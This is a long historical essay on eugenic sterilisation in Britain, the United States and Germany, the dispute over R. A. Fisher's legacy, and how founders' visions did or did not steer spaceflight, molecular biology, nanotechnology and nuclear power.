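British eugenicists had a university chair, a journal and the support of distinguished scientists, but Parliament never passed the sterilisation law they wanted. In the United States, doctors sterilised about 60,000 people under state eugenic laws. German doctors sterilised more than 350,000 under the Nazis, who later murdered patients.

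### Britain: confinement without a sterilisation law

The Eugenics Education Society lobbied for the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which was its main early success. The Act allowed authorities to indefinitely confine people they judged "feeble-minded". Some eugenists had wanted sterilisation too, but confinement also kept people from having children. Punnett had told an international eugenics congress in London in 1912 that feeble-mindedness strictly followed Mendel's laws and that segregation could eliminate it.

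Hansard's *mental defectives*, part of Parliament's official record, lists 4,411 people detained under the Act at the end of 1916, 28,112 at the end of 1931 and 60,457 at the end of 1955. The 1955 figure includes 6,336 people living outside the institutions on licence. Each figure is a count for a single day, so the total ever detained must be higher. The figures do not show how much of the confinement was due to eugenics, because the institutions also housed people who needed care.

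On 21 July 1931 Major A. G. Church, a Labour MP, asked the Commons for leave to introduce the Eugenics Society's sterilisation bill. The bill required consent from the patient, from a spouse, parent or guardian, and from the national Board of Control, and then approval from a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. Church weakened the case for these safeguards by admitting, according to Hansard, that he personally saw the bill as "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilisation. He also cited studies from various countries as scientific support, but little was known about how much mental deficiency was hereditary, and their estimates ranged from 45 to 80 per cent.

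Another Labour member, Dr Morgan, replied that this was "class legislation". He blamed much mental deficiency on poverty, malnutrition and bad midwifery, and said that nobody could ask a child of ten to agree to lifelong sterility. Some of his biology was muddled, but his objections about class and consent were strong. The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire count 130 Labour members among the opponents. But some on the left voted for the bill, including Labour's Ellen Wilkinson and Eleanor Rathbone, an independent whose scheme for family allowances Fisher had adapted.

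The campaign continued after the defeat. In 1932 the government appointed a committee chaired by Laurence Brock. Fisher was a member, and analysed local authorities' returns on the children of people certified as mentally defective. The committee rejected compulsion but unanimously recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation. Supporters in a debate recorded in Hansard (1934) thought the subject had at last become "a question of practical politics", but no government acted on the report.

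Some people wanted to be sterilised. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in the Eugenics Society's files for 1930 to 1936, nine of them from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on their condition. One was Mr H, a working man with deformed hands and feet, whose sixth child had inherited the condition. Members of the Society's council paid for his operation in February 1931. The Society's general secretary, Blacker, then drafted a letter to the press for Mr H to send as his own, complaining that only the rich could afford sterilisation. The Society reprinted it as a leaflet. Mr H appears to have sincerely supported the cause, but he was also a useful spokesman because his ability to consent was not in doubt, as it was for the people the 1931 bill had covered.

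### The United States: sterilisation by state law

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. Twenty years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Aylward and colleagues note that testimony from geneticists helped to secure the ruling. The biologist Charles Davenport had founded the Eugenics Record Office in New York state, and his colleague Harry Laughlin wrote a model sterilisation law, after which another 18 states passed laws. *Kallmann Syndrome*, a history of one eugenist's career, lists epileptics, alcoholics, the blind, the deaf and the poor among the people eugenists proposed to sterilise. Haldane wrote in the 1920s that science gave many American eugenic practices no more support than the gospels had given the Inquisition.

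The usual estimate, which the historian Alexandra Minna Stern (2021) also gives, is about 60,000 sterilisations in 32 US states between 1907 and the 1970s. *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts the number at almost 70,000. California performed about a third of the operations. Stern found more than 20,000 patient records and forms there, but Scientific American reported that her team did not know which of the people recommended for sterilisation had undergone it.

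Utah's records are more complete. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) confirmed 830 sterilisations between 1925 and 1974. Of the 381 people whose approximate age is known, 249 were under twenty, including one child under ten. These ages may not be typical of the whole group, because the main archive withheld birth years before 1929. In one case from 1928, a teenage girl told a local religious leader that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her, and she ended up in the state hospital, where doctors diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilised her.

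Utah's original sterilisation law applied to inmates who, "by the laws of heredity", would probably have children with similar afflictions. By the 1950s it was increasingly clear that genetics could not justify this. In 1961 the legislature dropped the hereditary requirement and allowed officials to sterilise people who seemed unlikely to become capable parents. The operations continued for more than a decade. Tabery and colleagues used life tables, which give the chance of surviving from one age to the next, to estimate that about 54 of the victims were still alive in 2023. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people who had lived in institutions survived as long as everyone else.

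The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* describes an investigation that found at least 144 women in California's prisons were sterilised without proper informed consent between 2005 and 2012. A prison doctor defended the expense by comparing it with the cost of welfare for "unwanted children". This argument about money, which Church had also made in 1931, required no theory of heredity.

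### Germany: from sterilisation to murder

The Nazi government's 1933 Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases drew on American examples, including Laughlin's model law and the laws of Indiana and California. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (2023) found that medical experts helped devise the sterilisation laws and took part in sterilising more than 350,000 people, according to DW. The Conversation's *Forced sterilization policies in the US targeted minorities and those with disabilities* gives a total of about 400,000. Even the lower figure comes to about 30,000 a year, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year in the United States, which had roughly twice as many people.

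Between 1939 and 1941 the Nazi regime gassed 70,000 institutionalised patients in the T4 programme, and it later used methods from the programme in the extermination camps, according to Scimex's *Reflecting on medicine's role in the Holocaust*. Vogel (2023), in *Medical education must include the field’s Nazi past, expert panel urges*, puts the total murdered in the "euthanasia" programmes at more than 200,000.

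German geneticists backed the eugenic laws and gave them scientific prestige. The idea of killing patients also had other sources. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* recounts that in 1920 a psychiatrist, Alfred Hoche, and a lawyer, Karl Binding, proposed destroying "life unworthy of life". Before the killing began, Germany's sterilisation law had accustomed doctors to sorting patients by their supposed value to the nation. Sterilisation did not lead inevitably to murder, however, since American states sterilised people for decades without adopting a programme of killing patients.

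### Why the results differed

Eugenists had scientific support in all three countries, so that support alone cannot explain why their success varied so much. Britain had Fisher, a unanimous government committee and a Genetical Society that stayed silent. Eugenists there still failed, largely because the people most likely to face sterilisation were working-class and the Labour Party had many seats in Parliament. Doubts about consent and scepticism among asylum doctors also contributed.

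American eugenicists who were defeated in one state legislature could still win in another. Most of their targets were inmates of public institutions who had little political influence and, after 1927, could expect little help from the federal courts. In Germany the Nazis had suppressed the opposition parties that might have fought the law.

Democracy and a strong labour movement did not always prevent compulsory sterilisation. From 1935 to 1975, Swedish law allowed doctors to recommend sterilisation without the patient's consent, and a labour party governed for nearly all of that time. Class politics therefore explains the British vote better than it explains the pattern across Europe.

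Genetics contributed more than statistics to the American and German laws. Officials in Utah could declare someone a probable parent of defective children without using any statistics. In Britain, where statisticians contributed most to the arguments, Parliament rejected the bill. But scientists elsewhere gave legislators a respectable reason to pass laws that outlasted the science, as Utah's change of wording in 1961 shows.

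### Removing names and apologising

UCL began an inquiry into its history of eugenics in 2018 and published the chair's report in February 2020. That June it removed the names of Galton and Pearson from two lecture theatres and a building because of their part in eugenics. In January 2021 it formally apologised for its role in developing and legitimising the movement. By then its genetics department had also renamed the R. A. Fisher Centre for Computational Biology, citing Fisher's support for eugenics "long after it had become an outmoded concept".

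Cain, who supported renaming the centre, thought the inquiry's report focused too much on Galton, who never worked at UCL, and neglected employees such as Fisher. In a separate report, a majority of the inquiry's members asked for more attention to the university's own staff. The criticism was reasonable, because Galton was a donor, and UCL could learn little about its own conduct by studying him.

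In June 2020 the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies, which represents American and Canadian statisticians, dropped R. A. Fisher's name from its award and lecture because of his links to eugenics. The honour became the Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship. Rothamsted and the Society for the Study of Evolution also stopped using his name for honours or buildings.

On 7 June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, undergraduates at Gonville and Caius, Fisher's Cambridge college, began a petition to remove a stained-glass window in his honour from the dining hall. They cited his views on race and his support for eugenics, and the college council agreed three weeks later. The window dated from 1989 and commemorated his statistics rather than his politics, since it depicted a Latin square, an arrangement of treatments that he used in field trials. Oxford's Faculty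 of History notes that his life and work then attracted more interest than at almost any time since his death, so it is hard to argue that the college had erased him from history.

In January 2023 the American Society of Human Genetics published a report on its history and apologised for some of its early leaders' part in the eugenics movement, and for failing at times to oppose other harms and injustices in genetics. Aylward and colleagues argue that genetics societies now have a duty to speak out when people misuse their science. Their example is the gunman who carried out a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 and justified it with misreadings of genetics research. In Nautilus' *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience* (2026), the anthropologist Rebecca Sear says that eugenics is experiencing "a fully-fledged revival". If she is right, removing eugenicists' names will do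 less good than correcting false claims as people make them, which the Genetical Society declined to do in 1934.

### The dispute over Fisher

In January 2021, Bodmer and colleagues published an account of Fisher in *Heredity*, a journal he had co-founded. Critics saw it as a defence of his eugenics. The following month, the Genetics Society and the journal's editors approached Aylward and colleagues about an independent history, which appeared in 2026. Bodmer's and Aylward's groups both regard Fisher as a great scientist and agree that he advocated eugenics, but they differ about how central eugenics was to his work and how to interpret what he wrote after the Second World War.

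Bodmer and colleagues emphasise that many of Fisher's contemporaries shared his views, that his methods have helped to save millions of lives, and that he wanted sterilisation to be voluntary. They also describe his friendship with the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his help for a Jewish refugee scientist. But the Brock committee, whose report Fisher supported, would have allowed "voluntary" sterilisation with only a parent's or guardian's consent if the patient could not give their own.

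The most damaging document is a reference that Fisher wrote in November 1948 for Otmar von Verschuer, a German geneticist who wanted a professorship in Frankfurt. Verschuer had been involved in Nazi racial policy, and Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, had been his student and wartime collaborator. Fisher wrote that the Nazi Party had sincerely wanted to improve Germany's hereditary stock, especially through the "elimination of manifest defectives". He did not doubt that Verschuer had supported such a movement, "as I should have done".

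Some readers have taken "elimination" to mean killing. Fisher's former pupil Edwards argues in *R. A. Fisher’s comment on Otmar von Verschuer in 1948* that Fisher meant the gradual disappearance of a hereditary condition as affected people had fewer children. Fisher had used the word in this sense in the title of his 1924 article on mental defect, and Edwards is probably right that he was not endorsing murder. Edwards is less convincing when he says that Fisher had only voluntary measures in mind. Fisher went on to mention the "drafting and administration of laws intended to this end", and the Nazi sterilisation law was compulsory. However, Aylward and colleagues go a little too far when they paraphrase Fisher as saying he would have supported the Nazis, since he said he would have supported a movement to eliminate "defectives".

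Bodmer and colleagues suggest that Fisher may naively have given Verschuer, a fellow geneticist, the benefit of the doubt. Richard Goldschmidt, whom the Nazis had forced out of his post because he was Jewish, also recommended Verschuer. Hermann Muller praised Verschuer's research but would not recommend him because of his Nazi associations, so a geneticist at the time could judge the research and the associations separately. Bodmer and colleagues still find it strange that Fisher ignored, or did not know about, the well-documented part German geneticists had played in Nazi policy during the 1930s.

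Fisher also objected to UNESCO's statement on race, issued in response to Nazi antisemitism. In comments published in 1952, he wanted it to say that there was "a firm basis for believing" that human groups differed in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development, because they differed in a very large number of genes. Bodmer and colleagues describe this as anticipating a possibility, which understates what he wrote. His conclusion does not follow from his premise. Groups can differ in the frequencies of many genes without differing on average in intellect, and we cannot infer the size or direction of any difference from the number of genes that differ.

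These were not simply the views of the time. Cain reports that UNESCO consulted hundreds of scientists and that Fisher was one of only three who objected. Muller and another eminent geneticist, A. H. Sturtevant, also thought that inherited mental differences between races were likely, but they gave more weight to the environment. In a private 1954 letter quoted by Bodmer and colleagues, Fisher supported equal rights for all citizens but regretted "propaganda in favour of miscegenation in North America", meaning marriage and childbearing between races. He was sure it could "do nothing but harm".

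The post-war evidence supports Aylward and colleagues' view that Fisher published less on eugenics without changing his mind. But his defenders are right to correct exaggerations. The historian Richard Evans, who supported removing the Caius window, wrote that Fisher had estimated 17 per cent of the British population to be "defectives". The figure was Fisher's prediction of how much the number of cases would fall after one generation of sterilisation.

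Scholars disagree about whether to honour Fisher. Bodmer and colleagues think his contributions outweigh his eugenic ideas. The historian Lawrence Goldman, who introduced Edwards's article, asks whether Cambridge should also dishonour Newton for practising alchemy. The comparison is weak because alchemy, unlike eugenics, is not practised on other people. Goldman's stronger example is that the college still displays a portrait of Joseph Needham, a former Master who supported Mao Zedong. Cain thinks Fisher's work deserves respect but the man does not. This is a better reason for renaming a lecture than for removing a window that depicts a Latin square, because a statistician who gives a Fisher lecture accepts an honour in his name. Some of those statisticians may have the kind of marriage or parentage he thought harmful.

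### What surveys show about trust

Most of the relevant research measures Americans' stated willingness to take part in medical or genetic studies. Much of it concerns the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed 399 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated, even after an effective treatment existed. Tuskegee was an abuse of research subjects and not a eugenic programme, but it is the closest well-studied comparison.

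Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, describes a survey that tested the common assumption that its memory makes Black Americans refuse to join research. The survey team questioned 1,133 Black, Hispanic and white adults in four cities, and separately measured their willingness to take part and their fear of becoming "guinea pigs". Black respondents were 1.8 times as likely as white respondents to be highly fearful, but the three groups were about equally willing to participate. Distrust therefore does not always lead to refusal, although people do not always act as they say they would in a survey.

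*A Review of African Americans' Beliefs and Attitudes About Genomic Studies* found distrust throughout the research it covered. Participants often mentioned Tuskegee, and some feared that researchers might use findings about race for discrimination, eugenics or even genocide. The review doesn't show how common this fear is or how many people refuse to take part because of it. In one study, *Eliciting Willingness and Beliefs towards Participation in Genetic Psychiatric Testing*, 17 of 19 Black mothers at risk of depression were willing to give saliva for a genetic test. Only two expressed distrust about how others might use the information. Nineteen volunteers cannot represent Black Americans in general, but their answers are a reason not to assume that historical abuses determine everyone's attitude.

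People also have more immediate worries about genetic research, which they can hold without knowing the history of eugenics. *Beliefs and attitudes towards participating in genetic research* reports a population survey in which most respondents supported such research. Those who would not let researchers use their genetic material mainly objected to the loss of privacy or to having extra blood drawn, and very few had moral objections. The article also cites an older American government survey in which 63 per cent of respondents said they would not take part in genetic studies for fear that employers or insurers would discriminate against them.

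This literature often cites forced sterilisation as an explanation for distrust. *The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge*, a study of marginalised people in New York City, includes the sterilisation of Native American, Latino and Black people among the abuses that have contributed to mistrust. But the study relates willingness to take part in research to mistrust of medicine in general, which may also come from how doctors have treated the respondents themselves. *Public engagement with genomics* likewise lists past unethical research alongside cultural beliefs, fear of discrimination and poor representation of minorities.

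None of these studies isolates the effect of eugenics on trust, and none examines trust in statistics. Willingness to take part would be a poor measure of trust in statistics, because people can refuse to give a blood sample but seldom get to choose whether someone uses Fisher's methods to analyse the results.

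## Did founders' visions of the future steer other fields?

Galton, Pearson and Fisher campaigned for a political programme while building a science. Few founders do this, so their history may be a poor guide to how beliefs about the future usually affect a field. Spaceflight, molecular biology, nanotechnology and nuclear power are useful comparisons because some of the people who founded, funded or promoted them also had grand ideas about what humanity would become. But each field's development can also be explained without those ideas, for example by military demand or new instruments.

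### Tsiolkovsky and the perfection of humanity

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published the basic mathematics of space travel. According to his rocket equation, the speed a rocket gains equals the speed of its exhaust times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. To stay in orbit, a rocket must reach about 8 kilometres per second. If its exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, the logarithm has to be 2, so the rocket must weigh 7.4 times as much with fuel as without it, even ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up. Tsiolkovsky also proposed liquid fuels and rockets with several stages.

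Tsiolkovsky thought of rockets as a means to perfect humanity. According to Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, he expected people to leave Earth to escape overpopulation, asteroids and the death of the sun. Selective breeding and artificial reproduction would then produce a superior species, which would eventually shed its bodies and live as a kind of radiation. Tsiolkovsky believed that every atom could feel and sought happiness, so he thought it a duty to remove suffering from the whole universe. He proposed to do this by eliminating all animals, most plants and "defective" humans, as a gardener destroys "all the useless weeds". Most British eugenists wanted nothing so extreme. Buono (2025), in *The Province of All Mankind*, omits the proposed killing and presents the same philosophy as a hope that space travel would cure people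 of selfishness and war.

Hagemeister argues that the rocket calculations came out of this philosophy. However, most of the philosophical writings he quotes date from 1911 or later, so they are weak evidence of what motivated Tsiolkovsky in 1903. The equation does not depend on the philosophy. Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking Transylvanian, worked largely independently of Tsiolkovsky and of each other. All three concluded that multi-stage liquid-fuelled rockets could carry people into space, so reaching that conclusion evidently did not require a belief in happy atoms. But all three longed for space travel, so comparing them cannot show whether anyone would have done the work without that longing.

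Some writers trace the whole Soviet space programme to Russian mystics, starting with the Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to resurrect the dead and settle them on other planets. Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, thinks much of this literature "misses the mark". He gives more weight to popular science magazines, science fiction and the Bolsheviks' faith in technology, which together made space travel a craze in the 1920s. A Moscow exhibition in 1927 attracted nearly 12,000 visitors in two months, and its organisers hailed Tsiolkovsky as a prophet.

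The dates support Siddiqi. Tsiolkovsky paid to print his philosophy in small booklets, which soon became rare, and Hagemeister says that it attracted wider attention only in the 1970s. By then, the Soviet Union had already launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 and put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961. Soviet engineers could therefore admire Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets without knowing his philosophy.

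### Did enthusiasts or armies produce the space rocket?

In the 1970s the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued that spaceflight began as a social movement and owed little to ordinary commercial, military or scientific demand. *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (Bainbridge, 2002) restates the argument. In his account, isolated pioneers worked out the ideas, and their readers formed clubs. Energetic leaders, above all Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union, then took the movement on a "military detour" by persuading governments to pay for rockets. State space programmes eventually absorbed the movement.

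The German record fits the early part of this account well. The University of Heidelberg rejected Oberth's thesis on rockets as far-fetched, so he published it as a book with money borrowed from his wife. Enthusiasts founded a Society for Space Travel in 1927. The following May, two thousand guests in Berlin watched a rocket-powered car reach 147 miles per hour. Oberth and the science writer Willy Ley advised on a feature film about a journey to the Moon. Oberth was also supposed to build a working rocket for the film, but he did not finish it in time.

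The army then took over. The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), an interview with the historian Michael Neufeld, describes how officers looking for new weapons arranged for von Braun, a student in a Berlin rocket club, to write a secret thesis on liquid-fuel rockets in late 1932. Earlier that year, Ley had searched Berlin's libraries for evidence that rockets were useless in war. With the army's money, von Braun's group developed the V-2, a missile that carried a one-ton warhead and killed about 5,000 people, mostly in and around London and Antwerp. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died because of the programme.

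The German army deserves more credit for the V-2 than John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, gives it. He insists that the rocket was not "the fruit of military vision at all" and credits Oberth's science, popular fiction and von Braun's dream of flying to the Moon. But the army had its own advocate for rockets, Karl Becker. A review quoted in Penguin Random House's *The Rocket and the Reich* credits him with arousing the army's interest. The early rocket societies could never have afforded the V-2. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) reports historian Frank Winter's conclusion that these societies mainly created a generation ready to accept spaceflight. Governments had tended to dismiss the idea until rockets met a military or political need.

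The V-2's weakness as a weapon gives Bainbridge's argument more support. Neufeld calls it an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a bomb and thinks Germany would have done better to build aircraft. A purely practical army might have given up on it. But armies sometimes buy bad weapons for their own reasons, and Hitler approved production after a successful test in October 1942, long after rearmament had made money plentiful. Germany therefore had young men who knew about liquid-fuel rockets because of the movement, but military ambition determined who paid them and what they built. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun, apparently because he had said at a party that the main task was to build a spaceship. He evidently still wanted to build one, but he kept working on the missile.

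Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward both the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as ten years. Korolev's engineers designed Sputnik's rocket to carry a nuclear warhead. *The Red Rockets' Glare*, the Social Science Research Council's summary of Siddiqi's longer history, says that Soviet engineering and imagination developed together, and that the same people promoted space travel while working secretly on rockets. This account is more plausible than one that treats rocketry as only a movement or only a weapons programme.

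The pioneers' political hopes fared worst. Buono describes a widespread belief that space exploration would bring peace, because it would give aggressive nations another outlet, force them to share the cost, and let travellers see a planet without borders. In 1931 Oberth hoped that rockets would become so terrible that the world would have to outlaw war. David Lasser, the socialist who led the American Interplanetary Society, expected the same and thought that only a united Earth could build a spaceship. Instead, two rival superpowers built spaceships separately while aiming missiles at each other. Buono shows that the hope of peace survived in the language of American space policy, but it had little effect on who developed rockets or why.

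### Von Braun's plan for NASA

After the war von Braun moved to the United States, where he influenced NASA's plans more than the programs it carried out. In *Collier's* magazine from 1952 and on Disney television from 1955, he promised Americans a reusable shuttle, a space station, a landing on the Moon and an expedition to Mars. In a chapter of NASA's history of its first fifty years, Neufeld examines how far this sequence guided the agency.

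The clearest case came in 1969, when Thomas Paine, NASA's head and an admirer of the *Collier's* articles, wanted to use the success of the Moon landing to win support for a larger programme. He asked von Braun to present a plan for a Mars expedition that would leave Earth orbit in November 1981. President Nixon refused to support it, and only the shuttle survived. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a station, Moon bases and Mars outposts, partly because NASA's engineers had little else to suggest, and this plan soon failed too. Presidents who asked for ideas got something like von Braun's sequence, but they and Congress decided what to fund.

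Von Braun's personal beliefs also shaped the sequence less than it seems. In 1962 a probe found that Venus was hot enough to melt lead, which left Mars as the obvious place for people to land after the Moon. Von Braun willingly postponed the shuttle and the station when President Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets to the Moon. In 1970 he denied being "the Mars or bust guy" at NASA.

Public demand cannot explain the Moon landing either. Bainbridge cites national surveys in which 7.8 per cent of Americans wanted to spend more on space in 1973 and 10.8 per cent in 1998. He takes these low figures as a reason to hope for another social movement, which makes him an advocate of spaceflight as well as a sociologist of it. But the figures fit the Cold War explanation just as well. Eisenhower had wanted NASA to have a billion dollars a year and use mostly robotic spacecraft. Kennedy and Johnson quintupled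 its budget while the race with the Soviet Union lasted, and by 2002 nobody had travelled beyond low Earth orbit for thirty years.

### The Rockefeller Foundation's science of man

Molecular biology explains living things by the structure and behaviour of their molecules. The mathematician Warren Weaver made no major discoveries in the field, but he funded its early research through the Rockefeller Foundation, which hired him in 1932 to run its natural sciences programme. The next year he began looking for researchers with strong laboratory skills who would work on biological problems. He later coined the term "molecular biology". Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, quotes his belief that biology was ready for a "movement of really heroic dimensions" if it adopted the precise tools of physics and chemistry.

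One of these tools was X-ray diffraction, in which a researcher passes X-rays through a crystal or fibre and uses the pattern of scattered rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. Another was the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink. How fast they sink helps researchers work out their mass. Both tools were too expensive for most biology departments to buy without outside help.

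In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), the historian Lily Kay argues that scientists and foundations directed biology toward "a preconceived vision of science and society", in the words of the description on the bookseller's site Schweitzer Online. According to the contents list at Fishpond, she called the first chapter "Social Control", after what she saw as the Foundation's agenda in the human sciences. The Foundation's officers wanted a science of man that would help experts manage human behaviour. A 1934 progress report on Weaver's programme included the question of whether genetics could become so sound that people might "hope to breed, in the future, superior men". Kay concluded that eugenic aims had helped shape the programme, even though its leaders kept their distance from the old eugenics movement.

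The historian Robert Kohler described Weaver mainly as a manager, in an account that began with a 1976 article cited in Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life*. According to Kohler, Weaver had to find a distinctive programme for his division, win over the trustees, and choose among projects that scientists were willing to do. Scientists had their own plans and learned to describe them in terms that would attract a grant. On this view, talk of controlling human nature was partly a way to sell biology to trustees who wanted practical benefits, so it is better evidence of what trustees liked to hear than of what happened in laboratories.

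Pnina Abir-Am doubted that the Foundation had done as much for molecular biology as its admirers claimed. In a 1982 article she argued that it mostly moved established techniques, and the authority of physicists and chemists, into biology. It was less willing to support bolder projects, such as the institute that Joseph Needham and his colleagues wanted to set up in Cambridge to study how the chemistry of an embryo produces its form. If she is right, the Foundation did more to favour certain kinds of scientist than to create a new science, and it later received credit for discoveries it had not planned.

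Individual careers help to weigh these accounts. The chemist Linus Pauling was studying the structure of minerals when Weaver made it clear that the Foundation would rather pay for work on biological molecules. Pauling turned to haemoglobin and other proteins, and later discovered one of the main ways protein chains coil. The money clearly changed what he studied. But the physicist Max Delbrück took up biology because of a lecture by Niels Bohr in 1932, several years before a Rockefeller fellowship brought him to Caltech.

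The results are harder to connect with the vision. In the 1930s most of the researchers Weaver supported expected proteins to explain heredity, but genes turned out to consist of DNA. The structure of DNA gives no reason to manage human behaviour or breed superior people. Kay makes a good case that foundations influenced who studied life, with what equipment and on what scale, but her evidence for social control is more about the Foundation's hopes than the biology it paid for. *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the Foundation with establishing the field "almost singlehandedly", but its publisher, Philanthropy Roundtable, is an association of donors and has an obvious reason to believe this.

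### How nanotechnology dropped Drexler's machines

In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for an international group called the Club of Rome, warned that a growing population and economy would exhaust the Earth's resources. This problem was the starting point for Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He was first drawn to the space colonies that the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed as a way to escape the planet's limits. He later concluded that people could overcome those limits on Earth by learning to build things atom by atom. The historian Patrick McCray tells both men's stories in *The Visioneers*. According to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, each believed that his technology refuted the report's thesis.

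In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that would put reactive molecules exactly where a builder wanted them. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of it. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves. After doubling 56 times, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁶ of them, which together could place a gram of atoms in less than a second. Drexler expected such machines to make goods cheaply, repair the body and make space accessible. The best-known fear about them was based on the same doubling: assemblers that escaped control would turn the living world into "grey goo".

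Besides writing about nanotechnology, Drexler set up an institute to prepare for it and testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1992. In *The Visioneers*, a review of McCray's book, Perkins explains that McCray calls people like Drexler "visioneers", a blend of "visionary" and "engineer". The historian Cyrus Mody, in a *Nature* review quoted by Schweitzer Online, agrees that Drexler "helped to put nanotechnology on political agendas in the early 1990s".

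Meanwhile, laboratories had reached the same scale by other routes. In 1981 two IBM physicists in Zurich invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a fine needle across a surface and can show individual atoms. In 1989 other IBM researchers used one to arrange 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM". Chemists had discovered the buckyball, a football-shaped carbon molecule, in 1985, and chip makers were shrinking their circuits every year. None of this work depended on Drexler's assemblers, and without him governments would probably have paid for much of the same research, though perhaps under several names and with less excitement.

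President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at Caltech in January 2000. He promised materials ten times as strong as steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across. These promises resembled Drexler's in scale but did not include Drexler's machines. The programme mostly funded new materials, electronics and chemistry.

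Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the buckyball, explained in 2001 why he thought assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and these "fat fingers" would not fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed out that cells already contain programmable molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins. An assembler would likewise bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and they would then react.

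Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler said his factories would use mechanical parts, such as conveyors, to guide the molecules. Smalley did not believe pushing molecules together would produce the right reaction, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-replicating machines.

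Drexler's case was stronger in the argument about fingers, because his design did not require the fingers Smalley attacked. Smalley's question about chemistry outside water was harder to answer. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can follow instructions, but not that they can build a diamond. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would eventually achieve, and it called for experiments.

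Officials and chemists had practical reasons to prefer Smalley's side even before that. The grey goo story threatened public support for sunscreens and computer chips that had nothing to do with assemblers. In its November 2003 nanotechnology law, Congress asked for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join by themselves, instead of Drexler's molecular manufacturing. Drexler had helped persuade politicians that working at the scale of atoms could transform the economy, but the people who received the money used it for their own projects.

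### Electricity too cheap to meter

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of great famines, safe travel at high speed and much longer lives. Strauss ran the agency that controlled US reactor research, though he had not discovered anything about nuclear power himself.

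Defenders of the industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in secret, not fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in ordinary reactors. The historian Thomas Wellock examined Strauss's papers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found no evidence for this. Strauss discussed fission throughout the speech. A few days later, a radio interviewer asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he disclosed the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that it was a very long-range prospect.

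Electricity companies disliked the phrase because they knew that fuel was a small part of their customers' bills. If fuel made up a fifth, for example, free fuel would cut a £10 bill to £8, and the company would still have to charge for power stations, cables and staff. The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea "a myth". The trade magazine *Electrical World* said that utilities would welcome many more customers, each with a meter.

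Strauss's own policy is further evidence that the forecast did not steer the industry. In June 1956 he opposed proposals in Congress for a large, government-financed programme of atomic power stations, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*. "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race," he said of the Soviet Union. He preferred to leave most of the building to private companies, although someone who expected almost free electricity might have wanted the government to build the stations as fast as it could.

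The navy had more influence on reactor design. It needed compact engines for submarines that could stay underwater for weeks, so its engineers chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water under pressure. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the first large American nuclear power station, used the same type when it opened in 1957. Manufacturers already knew how to build this type, which came to dominate the market along with a closely related design. Military need therefore determined the type of reactor, which forecasts of abundance could not have done.

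Alvin Weinberg, who had helped to design early reactors and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 1955, believed that nuclear power could supply humanity with almost unlimited energy. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made "a Faustian bargain with society". In exchange for this energy, society would need "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to. Somebody would have to run reactors carefully for generations and guard the radioactive waste for much longer.

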